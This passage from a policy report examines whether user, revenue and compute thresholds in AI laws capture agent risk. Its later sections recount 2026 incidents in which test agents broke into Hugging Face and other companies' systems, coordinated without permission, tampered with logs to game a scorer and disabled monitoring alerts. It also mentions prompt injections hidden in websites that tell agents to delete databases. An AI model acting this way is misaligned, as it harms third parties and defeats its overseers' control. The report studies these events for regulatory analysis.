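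California, New York and Illinois now use the same threshold, so any mistake in it affects all three. A laboratory that falls below it in one state falls below it in the others, and no state has a different test that might cover that laboratory.

### Counting the users of a service

Other recent laws count a service's users. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses revenue and user numbers only to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative. A company with no address or office in the country must appoint one if it meets any of three tests in the government's decree. The representative deals with the ministry on the company's behalf, for example by submitting safety documents. The Act's safety duties for the most powerful systems depend instead on training compute, starting at 10^26 operations.

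China's rules on human-like interactive AI services, in force since July 2026, cover services such as companion chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft required a provider to carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial authorities when it launched such a service, and again when the service reached a set number of users. California's SB 942, passed in 2024, applies to popular generators of AI images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start to August 2026.

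| Law | What is counted | Value | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | The company's total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about $700 million) | Appoint a local representative |
| The same | Its revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (about $7 million) | The same |
| The same | Average daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year | 1 million | The same |
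| China, rules on human-like services (December 2025 draft) | Registered users, or monthly active users | 1 million registered, or 100,000 active | Carry out a security assessment and report it |
| California, SB 942 | Monthly visitors or users of a generative AI system that the public can access in the state | More than 1 million | Offer a free detection tool and put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio |

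Of these tests, China's matches its count most closely to the harm, because the people who might become dependent on a companion chatbot, or be mishandled by it when in distress, are its users. The draft also required the assessment to cover users' ages and how long they use the service. These are further measures of exposure, since an hour a day with a chatbot poses a different risk from a minute. Using two counts also makes sense because each covers services the other would miss. A service with 1.2 million accounts but only 20,000 active users meets the first threshold, and one with 300,000 accounts and 110,000 active users meets the second.

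User count is a weaker measure of exposure in SB 942. A fake video mainly deceives its viewers, most of whom never visit the generator that made it. The number of users is therefore a proxy for the number of fakes in circulation, and a poor one if a few people make most of them. The law does not cover a generator with 40,000 customers who each make 500 videos a month, or 20 million in total, but it does cover one with 2 million monthly visitors who each make one video, or 2 million in total.

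Daily users are an especially awkward measure for agents. People have to open a chatbot each time they want an answer, but a good agent can work for days after a single instruction. Suppose 2 million people in South Korea each give an agent one task a week, and it works on the task every day until the next one. If their instructions are spread evenly over the week, about 286,000 people use the service on an average day, well under the decree's threshold of 1 million. Unless the ministry counts a person as a user on every day an agent works for them, its figure would fall as agents got better at working alone.

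South Korea's revenue tests may make up for this. An agent company with only 300 Korean business customers, each paying $30,000 a year, would have $9 million in AI revenue and would have to appoint a representative. Unlike the American tests, the AI revenue test leaves out the company's other business. A car manufacturer's car sales do not count toward the 10 billion won threshold, though they do count toward the 1 trillion won threshold.

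### The firm and the product

A company revenue test covers a firm whatever its model does, even before the model's release, when any user count would be zero. This is the test's main strength for agents, since some of the most serious accidents could happen before release.

A threshold based on a service's user count applies regardless of the provider's revenue. China's rules, for example, would cover a startup with $2 million in revenue that offered a free companion app to 3 million people using a model licensed from another company. The American revenue tests would not cover that startup even if it earned $2 billion, because it has never trained a frontier model.

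Companies can also avoid the two kinds of test in different ways. If the authorities count each app separately, a company could stay below a threshold of 100,000 active users by dividing its users among five similar companion apps with 90,000 each. Dividing revenue among affiliates would not work in the American states, which count affiliates' revenue toward the total. But a company with a dangerous model and no sales is already below a revenue threshold.

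In South Korea, a company qualifies if it meets any one of the tests for size, AI sales or users. The size test covers some companies whose AI reaches few people, such as a large foreign retailer with a little-used shopping assistant. This mistake does little harm, because the retailer only has to appoint a representative. The same breadth would be expensive in Illinois, where each company covered by mistake would need an independent audit every year.

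## 2025 to 2026: what accounts and revenue show about agents in use

The laws described so far set thresholds for users, accounts or revenue, not for what agents do. A regulator who wants to know how far an agent's effects spread therefore has to estimate this from those numbers. The estimate depends on three more quantities that link a customer's account to an effect on somebody else's computer, and by late 2026 researchers had published only partial evidence about them.

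### From an account to an outside action

An agent works by calling tools, which are programs that let it search a database, edit a file or send an email. Each use of a tool is one action. An outside action is one that reaches a person or a computer system beyond the customer's own organization. The number of outside actions in a month is

accounts × runs per account × actions per run × share of actions that reach outside.

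The table compares two hypothetical services, a chatbot with no tools and an agent for businesses.

| | Service A (chatbot) | Service B (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Agent runs per account each month | 0 | 500 |
| Actions per run | 0 | 40 |
| Share of actions that reach outside | None | 5 percent |
| Outside actions each month | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| At least 10,000 users? | Yes | No |

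Service B's customers start a million runs a month. Those runs contain 40 million actions, and 2 million of them reach outside. A law covering services with at least 10,000 users would apply to Service A but not Service B.

A user count measures only the first of the four numbers, although doubling any of them doubles the total. If B's customers set longer tasks and the average run grew from 40 actions to 400, outside actions would rise to 20 million a month with no new accounts. A third service might have 12,000 accounts that each start one run a month, with ten actions per run and 1 percent of actions reaching outside. It would pass the 10,000 line with only 1,200 outside actions a month.

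Knowing one of the numbers exactly doesn't help much if the other three are guesses. A regulator whose guesses could each be off by a factor of three might put the total 27 times too high or too low.

The total also measures only exposure. Checking a price on a shop's website and placing an order there both count as outside actions, but the order can do more damage. An agent that deletes its own customer's database takes no outside action, so for harm to customers only the first three numbers matter. Because the chain starts from customer accounts, it leaves out what a developer's own agents do during testing.

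### Falling prices and flat revenue

Revenue depends on price as well as use. Suppose Service B charges $2 a run, so its million runs a month bring in $2 million. It then halves the price to $1, and in response its customers start twice as many runs. Service B still has 2,000 accounts and revenue of $2 million a month, but outside actions have doubled to 4 million.

A fixed revenue threshold therefore allows more exposure every time prices fall. Each of B's runs includes two outside actions on average. A company that sold only these runs would reach $500 million in annual revenue after 500 million outside actions at $2 a run, or after a billion at $1 a run. If customers paid a flat monthly fee instead, revenue would not depend on the number of runs.

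PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as invoice processing and data entry, at half the price of two other models in its range. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over twelve months) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. This is what the example predicts if customers used the models more as prices fell. But revenue would also have stayed flat if few customers switched to the cheaper model and nobody's use changed, and the revenue figure doesn't show which happened.

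Revenue and use can be compared for the months before that. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and Anthropic's rose about 47 percent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The best public source on use is OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models from different developers. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. By the paper's count, the total number of tokens in requests where a model called a tool was 3.4 times as high in the third quarter as in the second.

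Agent use on OpenRouter more than tripled while the two largest developers' revenue grew by about half. Falling prices may explain some of the gap, but OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens, may have been gaining customers faster than the market, and also carries cheap models from other companies. The comparison is good evidence that revenue and agent use can grow at very different rates, but it doesn't reliably show how much exposure one dollar of OpenAI's revenue represents.

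User numbers and revenue don't track each other closely either. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, 8.5 percent of its weekly users, so over a billion people used it each week without paying for a subscription. PYMNTS reports that the number of paying customers rose only slightly in a quarter when revenue rose by half. Most of the revenue growth must have come from elsewhere, probably businesses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that business customers already bring in most of its revenue, according to an article in the Russian technology press, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

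Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently, according to that article. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion, but Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. The uncertainty about how to count cloud sales under SB 53 therefore arises in practice.

For these two companies, the difference has no legal effect. At third-quarter rates, OpenAI takes in $500 million in about five days and Anthropic in about three. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Both companies will stay above the $500 million threshold whether their customers run a million agents or a billion, so a state can't use the revenue test to tell how many agents are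 in use.

### Agent use on one platform

Borri and colleagues, who include economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and Yale, studied the effect of agents on hiring. To measure agent use, they classified a token as agentic if it belonged to a response that ended with a call to a software tool.

| Month | All tokens on OpenRouter (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
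| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5 percent |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5 percent |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 38.9 | 50.6 percent |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 120.2 | 63.8 percent |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8 percent |

Agentic tokens grew about 200-fold in a year, while all other tokens grew less than sixfold. The agentic share stayed between 8.2 and 8.7 percent from June to September 2025, then rose every month after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, on 29 September. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter, covered 100 trillion tokens, and OpenRouter processed almost five times as many in September 2026 alone.

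But token counts overstate the number of actions. In a sample from June to October 2026, agent requests used about 48,000 tokens on average and coding requests about 61,000, compared with about 9,500 for other requests. Agent and coding requests made up two-thirds of the sampled tokens but, at those averages, only about a quarter of the requests. If the average agentic request in September used between 48,000 and 61,000 tokens, there were roughly 6 to 8 billion such requests in 27 days.

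Each of those requests led to at least one tool call, so the figure is a very rough minimum for the number of actions on the platform. OpenRouter's records don't show how those actions divide into runs or how many reached outside systems. The volume of agent work in the records changed far more in one year than the number of customers plausibly could have, which makes an account a poor unit of measurement.

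### What the agents were doing

Anthropic, which sells agents, published the most detailed study of their actions, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company's researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who connect to its models through an API, and had its model Claude classify each one. About half the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Claude classified 73 percent of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 percent as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

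A regulator can't learn much from the share of actions that are irreversible, which is less than 1 percent, without knowing the volume. If the same share applied to the 6 to 8 billion agentic requests on OpenRouter in September, they would have included about 50 to 60 million irreversible actions, most of them harmless emails. This estimate applies a figure from one company's customers in the winter to many companies' customers in the fall, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. It also covers only OpenRouter, which handles 2 percent of the world's tokens.

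Anthropic says it could not reliably link separate API requests into one run, so it could not count runs per account or actions per run. It also could not tell whether financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it thinks many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the real share with human involvement is probably below 73 percent. To protect privacy, the researchers dropped groups of similar actions that had too few customers. This removes agents that do dangerous work but have few customers, and a user count misses the same agents.

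The company can follow whole Claude Code sessions because it runs the product itself. The agent's median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. Between January and mid-February the number of users doubled, while the longest stretches became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the new users set easier tasks. Exposure in those weeks would therefore appear to have doubled if measured only by user count, but to have fallen if measured only by the longest stretches.

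Supervision also changes as users gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they were probably still watching. But an account can carry more risk in its second year than in its first without changing the user count. Anthropic found in a later report that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, but an account used that heavily counts the same as one whose owner tried it once.

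The fourth number, the share of actions that reach outside, has the least evidence. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) addresses it by studying 177,436 tools that developers had published under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyze it and "action tools" that change something. He had download figures for 42,498 of the tools. Action tools accounted for 27 percent of use in November 2024 and 65 percent in February 2026.

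That 65 percent and Anthropic's 0.8 percent measure different things. Stein's action tools include those that edit a customer's own files, and such edits are usually reversible. He also used downloads as a proxy for use and did not observe whether agents called the tools after they were downloaded. Neither figure measures the share of actions that reach outside, which would include reading a competitor's website but exclude rewriting a company's internal database. Given these two studies, the 5 percent assumed for Service B could easily be several times too high or too low.

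Outsiders also cannot easily supply the missing number by counting the agents that contact them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index describes how agents work and what their developers publish, but it does not measure use.

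Company surveys show whether firms use agents, but not how many they run. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62 percent of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. A firm testing one agent and a firm running 10,000 would both count toward that 62 percent. The survey also predates most of the growth on OpenRouter.

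### A free agent with millions of users

Revenue and registration should measure exposure least accurately where many people use an agent without paying or signing up for it. The clearest case is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. People install it on their own computers, connect it to a model of their choice and give it instructions through messaging apps. It can work with a user's files, email, calendar and other accounts, and it needs the passwords or keys to do so, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains.

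It spread quickly in early 2026. A photograph published with Gordon's *'Raise a lobster'* (2026) shows people queuing in March at the Beijing headquarters of the search company Baidu to have it put on their laptops. By April the project claimed more than three million users, according to *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026), an AFP news agency report in Khaleej Times. By May more than 360,000 people had bookmarked its code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, making it the sixth most bookmarked project there. None of these numbers is a count of registered users, because people can install it without registering with the project.

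OpenClaw also has a public registry of add-ons, called skills, which are mostly written instructions that teach the agent a new task. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills in March and 65,175 in June. New listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that number by May. The excitement faded quickly, but the copies people installed in March did not disappear with it. Xiong and Zhang also lost two of their data sources during the study, when the registry's public history and the text of its comments went offline. A regulator that relied on such public data could lose it just as suddenly.

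Security problems grew along with use. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that about 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet and more than 30,000 had material security risks. AFP describes a separate experiment in which 20 researchers watched six agents built with OpenClaw and recorded about a dozen potentially dangerous actions, including deleting an email inbox and sharing personal information. Fortune (2026) quoted a security expert who said of OpenClaw that "the only rule is that it has no rules". *OpenClaw Frenzy Turns China Into Agentic AI’s Biggest Test Bed* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that China's government warned state-run firms not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

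The add-ons carry their own risks. Xiong and Zhang found wording associated with privileged access, such as running commands or reading passwords, in 85 percent of the add-ons whose text they could read. This wording alone doesn't prove that an add-on is dangerous, since many useful ones need such access. But 78 percent of the listings had no stars or comments from other users. The registry's three automatic scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 add-ons that all three had checked. In a small sample that two people reviewed by hand, the scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the add-ons that deserved a closer look.

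The number of reported flaws partly reflects how many people are looking for them. Of the 470 advisories, 73 came from a single coordinated audit. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) instead studies problems that users reported on Reddit and GitHub. OpenClaw has also improved. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of OpenClaw's own post, an outside audit that finished in September 2026 confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, and the project says it fixed every one that needed action.

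Registration counts can also overstate use. In early 2026 a developer told an agent running on OpenClaw to build Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that in less than a week Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, which had posted more than 100,000 messages. If the number of messages was close to 100,000, over a million of those agents had never posted. One person can register thousands of agents, and a rule that counted each agent as a user would have put Moltbook far over any threshold in the thousands within days.

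The EU and American thresholds can apply to OpenClaw only through the models it uses. It has no model of its own, so Annex XIII doesn't cover it, and its makers are not frontier developers under California or New York law, however popular it becomes. An OpenClaw user who connects it to a commercial model normally needs an account with the model's developer or with a service like OpenRouter, and pays for what the agent uses. If three million users each paid $10 a month (an invented figure), model developers and resellers would together take in $360 million a year. The revenue test would then count some of OpenClaw's use indirectly, as revenue of companies already far above the $500 million threshold.

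Even this indirect trace disappears if the user runs an open-weight model on the same computer, because the model's developer gets no fee. Some open-weight use does pass through OpenRouter, where Borri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between the weekly growth of agentic tokens on open-weight models and on closed ones. A regulator monitoring agents on Claude or GPT would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether agent use on open models grew in a given week.

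The revenue test can still cover an open-weight developer with another business, such as Meta with its advertising, but not a specialist laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue, even if its free model runs on millions of computers.

### What a count of users does capture

A count of users is still useful for some risks, such as dependence on a single supplier. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. If one of these model families went offline, many products with different names would stop working at the same time. This is the best-documented advantage of counting users, and it supports the EU's choice to count users of a model rather than users of each product. But the count has to include customers of the companies that build on the model, and it doesn't show which customers could quickly switch to another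 model.

The same fault can also appear everywhere at once. Suppose an agent has 2,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about 20 customers have one in a typical year, and a year with more than 40 would be extremely unusual. Now suppose the only danger is a hidden flaw in the shared model, with a 1 percent chance of causing failures in any year. All 2,000 customers would then have a failure in about one year in a hundred, and none would in the other years. The average is 20 a year in both cases, but in the second the number of customers determines how bad the worst year is.

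Stein makes this argument about models, since a fault in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. The reasoning is sound, but he reports no case of this happening. The evidence is stronger for shared software. The flaws that auditors confirmed in OpenClaw's code were presumably present in every copy of the affected versions, so the number of copies was a fair measure of how many people each flaw exposed. But that means counting installations, and OpenClaw's makers have no customer list to count them from.

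Popularity may also attract attackers. In the AFP report, Wendi Whitmore, chief security intelligence officer at Palo Alto Networks, expects agents to become top targets as their use spreads. Her company's researchers had already found instructions to agents hidden in websites, including one that told any agent reading it to delete its database. An attacker who plants such instructions gains more when more agents read them, so it is reasonable to expect attacks to increase with use. These studies show that people attack agents, but none measured whether attacks increase with the number of users. An agent's access also matters, since an attacker would often prefer one agent that can use a bank's payment system to a thousand that book restaurant tables.

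## June to September 2026: the tests applied to real agent incidents

The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 involved no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing agents built on their own models when the agents broke into other organizations' computers. Comparing these incidents with the laws' thresholds gives a rough check on what each threshold can cover.

### Who was affected

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, some of the agents searched other companies' systems for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of servers at the model-sharing site Hugging Face and obtained limited private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

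Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says the events did not affect OpenAI customer data. Both statements can be true because the datasets belonged to Hugging Face's customers.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had set up without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack.

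Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

That announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. For Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them Claude had broken into real organizations, three in all:

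- In four runs, Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

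Anthropic ran these tests with an outside firm, Irregular. By the time of the report, it had managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Much less is public about the other cases. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, from the Swiss news agency AWP, reports that models from Google and Meta also got into other companies' systems during tests.

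By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the complaint.

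### The three tests, case by case

The next table applies the three tests to each case as it stood at the time. For events in 2026, California's law uses 2025 revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures for training compute in their reports, so the entries in the last column are guesses based on the type of model involved.

| Case | Had the developer released the model? | EU user count (10,000 registered business users) | US revenue line ($500 million) | Training compute |
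|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model, Hugging Face, July | No | Zero users | Above, with billions of dollars | Probably above 10^26 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, same attack | Yes | Probably far above | Above | Probably above 10^26 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, from April | Not stated for the dates of the runs | Zero if before release, otherwise unknown | Above, with at least $650 million | Probably above 10^26 |
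| Anthropic's internal research model | No | Zero users | Above | Unknown |
| OpenAI models, Australian government websites, June (alleged) | Not stated | Unknown | Above | Unknown |
| Google's and Meta's models, in tests | Not stated | Unknown | Above, with more than $100 billion each | Unknown |

OpenAI's internal research model, which drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, is the clearest case. It had no outside users because OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI exceeds the revenue threshold because of ChatGPT and its other products, and would do so without the research model. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably passes the compute test as well. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so even the EU's lower compute threshold probably doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company.

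On 21 July OpenAI called this model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but by late August the company was calling it internal-only. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, so OpenAI would eventually have to publish one if the model was pre-release, but not if it stays internal.

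GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. This model was already publicly available and very likely had more than 10,000 business users in the EU. Those users had nothing to do with the attack, and their number would have been the same if OpenAI had never run the test, so passing the threshold is no more informative than the zero in the first row.

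For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April but does not say whether customers could already use either model when its agents broke in. The user count was therefore either zero or an unknown number of customers who, again, were not involved. The count is clearer for Anthropic's internal research model, which nobody outside the company and its testing partner used. The revenue test covers Anthropic in all three incidents.

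The last two rows are mostly unknowns, and they show how little an outsider can do with a test based on users or compute when the developer hasn't said which model was involved. The revenue test still gives an answer because it needs only the company's name. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which says nothing about their agents. (The American laws also require that the company has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, which is likely for all four companies.)

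The table largely confirms the expected pattern. A model under test can have no registered users, and the revenue test still covers its developer because of revenue from other products. However, every company in the table is enormous, and a revenue test would cover any company that size, so the table provides no evidence about how the test performs near $500 million.

### Fewer users and fewer safeguards

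Models under test have zero users, but they seem to be more dangerous than models on sale. Developers switch off some safeguards during hacking tests to measure what the model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. At a hundredfold difference, 10,000 test runs without those protections would produce as many attacks as a million runs with them, and would add no users. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and only on hacking tasks, which few customers set. But even if the true factor is ten, each test run would still be more hazardous than a run of the product.

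The number of runs is more useful. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, and at that rate a million similar runs would produce about 43. The estimate is crude, since four of the six came from a single test scenario and all six depended on an internet connection Anthropic didn't know about. Still, regulators need this kind of estimate, and no one can make it from customer numbers or revenue.

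All three tests also leave out the victims. Hugging Face and the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package would have been just as exposed if they had never opened an account with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What California's law required

OpenAI and Anthropic are large frontier developers, so all of SB 53's duties applied to them. The duties to summarize risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents were the most relevant here.

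At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta and German cases either. The main reason is how the law defines an incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that counts as a catastrophe.

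KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as a second reason that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The exclusion belongs to one part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. It applies only to evaluations designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking.

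OpenAI therefore arguably did have something to report. In a summary of the investigation, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (Greenblatt, 2026) writes that agents worked for days to trick the program that scored the test, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of models. But a scoring program may not count as a developer's "controls or monitoring", and an official could reasonably doubt that cheating on a test shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Snow testified 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, so he may not have known about the logs.

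A later discovery may fit the definition better. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were already in use inside the company, the exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply. It is still unclear whether their behavior was deceptive and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

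The public does not know whether any developer has filed an incident report, because companies send the reports to the state and they are not made public. The office must start publishing yearly anonymized summaries in 2027. At the August hearing, more than seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and is the legislator in charge of overseeing the law. Her remark did not accuse any company of violating it.

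In principle, the summaries about internal use could have given the state an earlier warning. OpenAI's timeline puts the first message between agents on 12 May and the first unintended internet access on 26 May, six weeks before the attack. A team inside the company saw some of this in late May. But the law requires a summary of the assessments a company makes, and the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. A summary of the company's risk assessments for April to June might well have left out the agents' activity.

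A broader definition of an incident might have worked better. If unintended internet access by an agent had been reportable within 15 days, and the team saw the first case on the day it happened, a report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The legislature did expect incidents inside companies, since the state's form must cover whether an incident was associated with internal use (text on Counsel Stack), but it set the level of harm too high for these incidents to require a report.

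Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the attack. OpenAI would have exceeded the threshold in either bill, so any difference would have come from SB 1047's heavier duties.

### What happened instead

Most of the public evidence came from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI chose to publish its account and invited METR and Redwood to investigate on its own terms. According to Mission Local, those terms limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and barred them from judging the company's safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Yet the law's reporting duty produced no public evidence about the largest known incident of its first year.

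The government responded through older laws that have no threshold for users, revenue or compute. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, and attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI for information, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

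The competition law carries small penalties, $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits, and either could cost the company far more than the fines.

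New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, so OpenAI had no obligations under them. New York's December 2025 text would probably have made an attack like this reportable, but the legislature had already replaced that wording with California's narrower definition. Even in 2027, an identical attack might not be reportable in New York. Illinois's audit could do more. OpenAI admits that it monitored most of its internal coding agents but did not run the same monitors on these tests. If OpenAI's framework promised such monitoring, an auditor would have had reason to ask about the omission.

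In the EU, GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly passes the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, so OpenAI has the stricter duties for it however many users it has, including the duty to report serious incidents. It is debatable whether copying private data from Hugging Face counts as serious harm to property, and even less clear whether the reporting duty covers the internal model that did most of the damage.

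### The developers nobody has checked

All the known cases come from large companies under close scrutiny. No small developer whose agents broke into another organization appears in the company reports, METR's investigation or the news coverage. The closest documented case is the experiment in which agents built with OpenClaw deleted an email inbox, but OpenClaw's makers don't train models, and the damage was limited to the experiment.

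This gap is weak evidence that small developers are safe, because finding such incidents is expensive. According to Infobae, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records and spending more than $500,000 a day on computing, and the work could take months. At that rate, a developer with $20 million in annual revenue would spend all of it in 40 days. Smaller developers would spend less because they have fewer records to search, but they also have fewer staff who know what to look for. Victims can't be relied on to report incidents either, as Anthropic's case showed.

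A lack of disclosed incidents has already proved to be poor evidence that a company had none. In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers as companies that had revealed no such incidents, and warned that this didn't mean there had been none. By November, Google and Meta were among the developers whose models had broken into other companies' systems.

If a laboratory with $30 million in revenue had trained OpenAI's research model and the same attack had followed, SB 53 would have required even less of it. The relevant duty in the lighter tier would have been to report critical safety incidents, and California officials say this attack wasn't one.

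## July to November 2026: proposals for different thresholds

Two federal proposals from 2026 keep training compute as the first test but change what follows. Both add spending on AI research, which can be large even in a laboratory with no customers. Neither counts users or agent runs.

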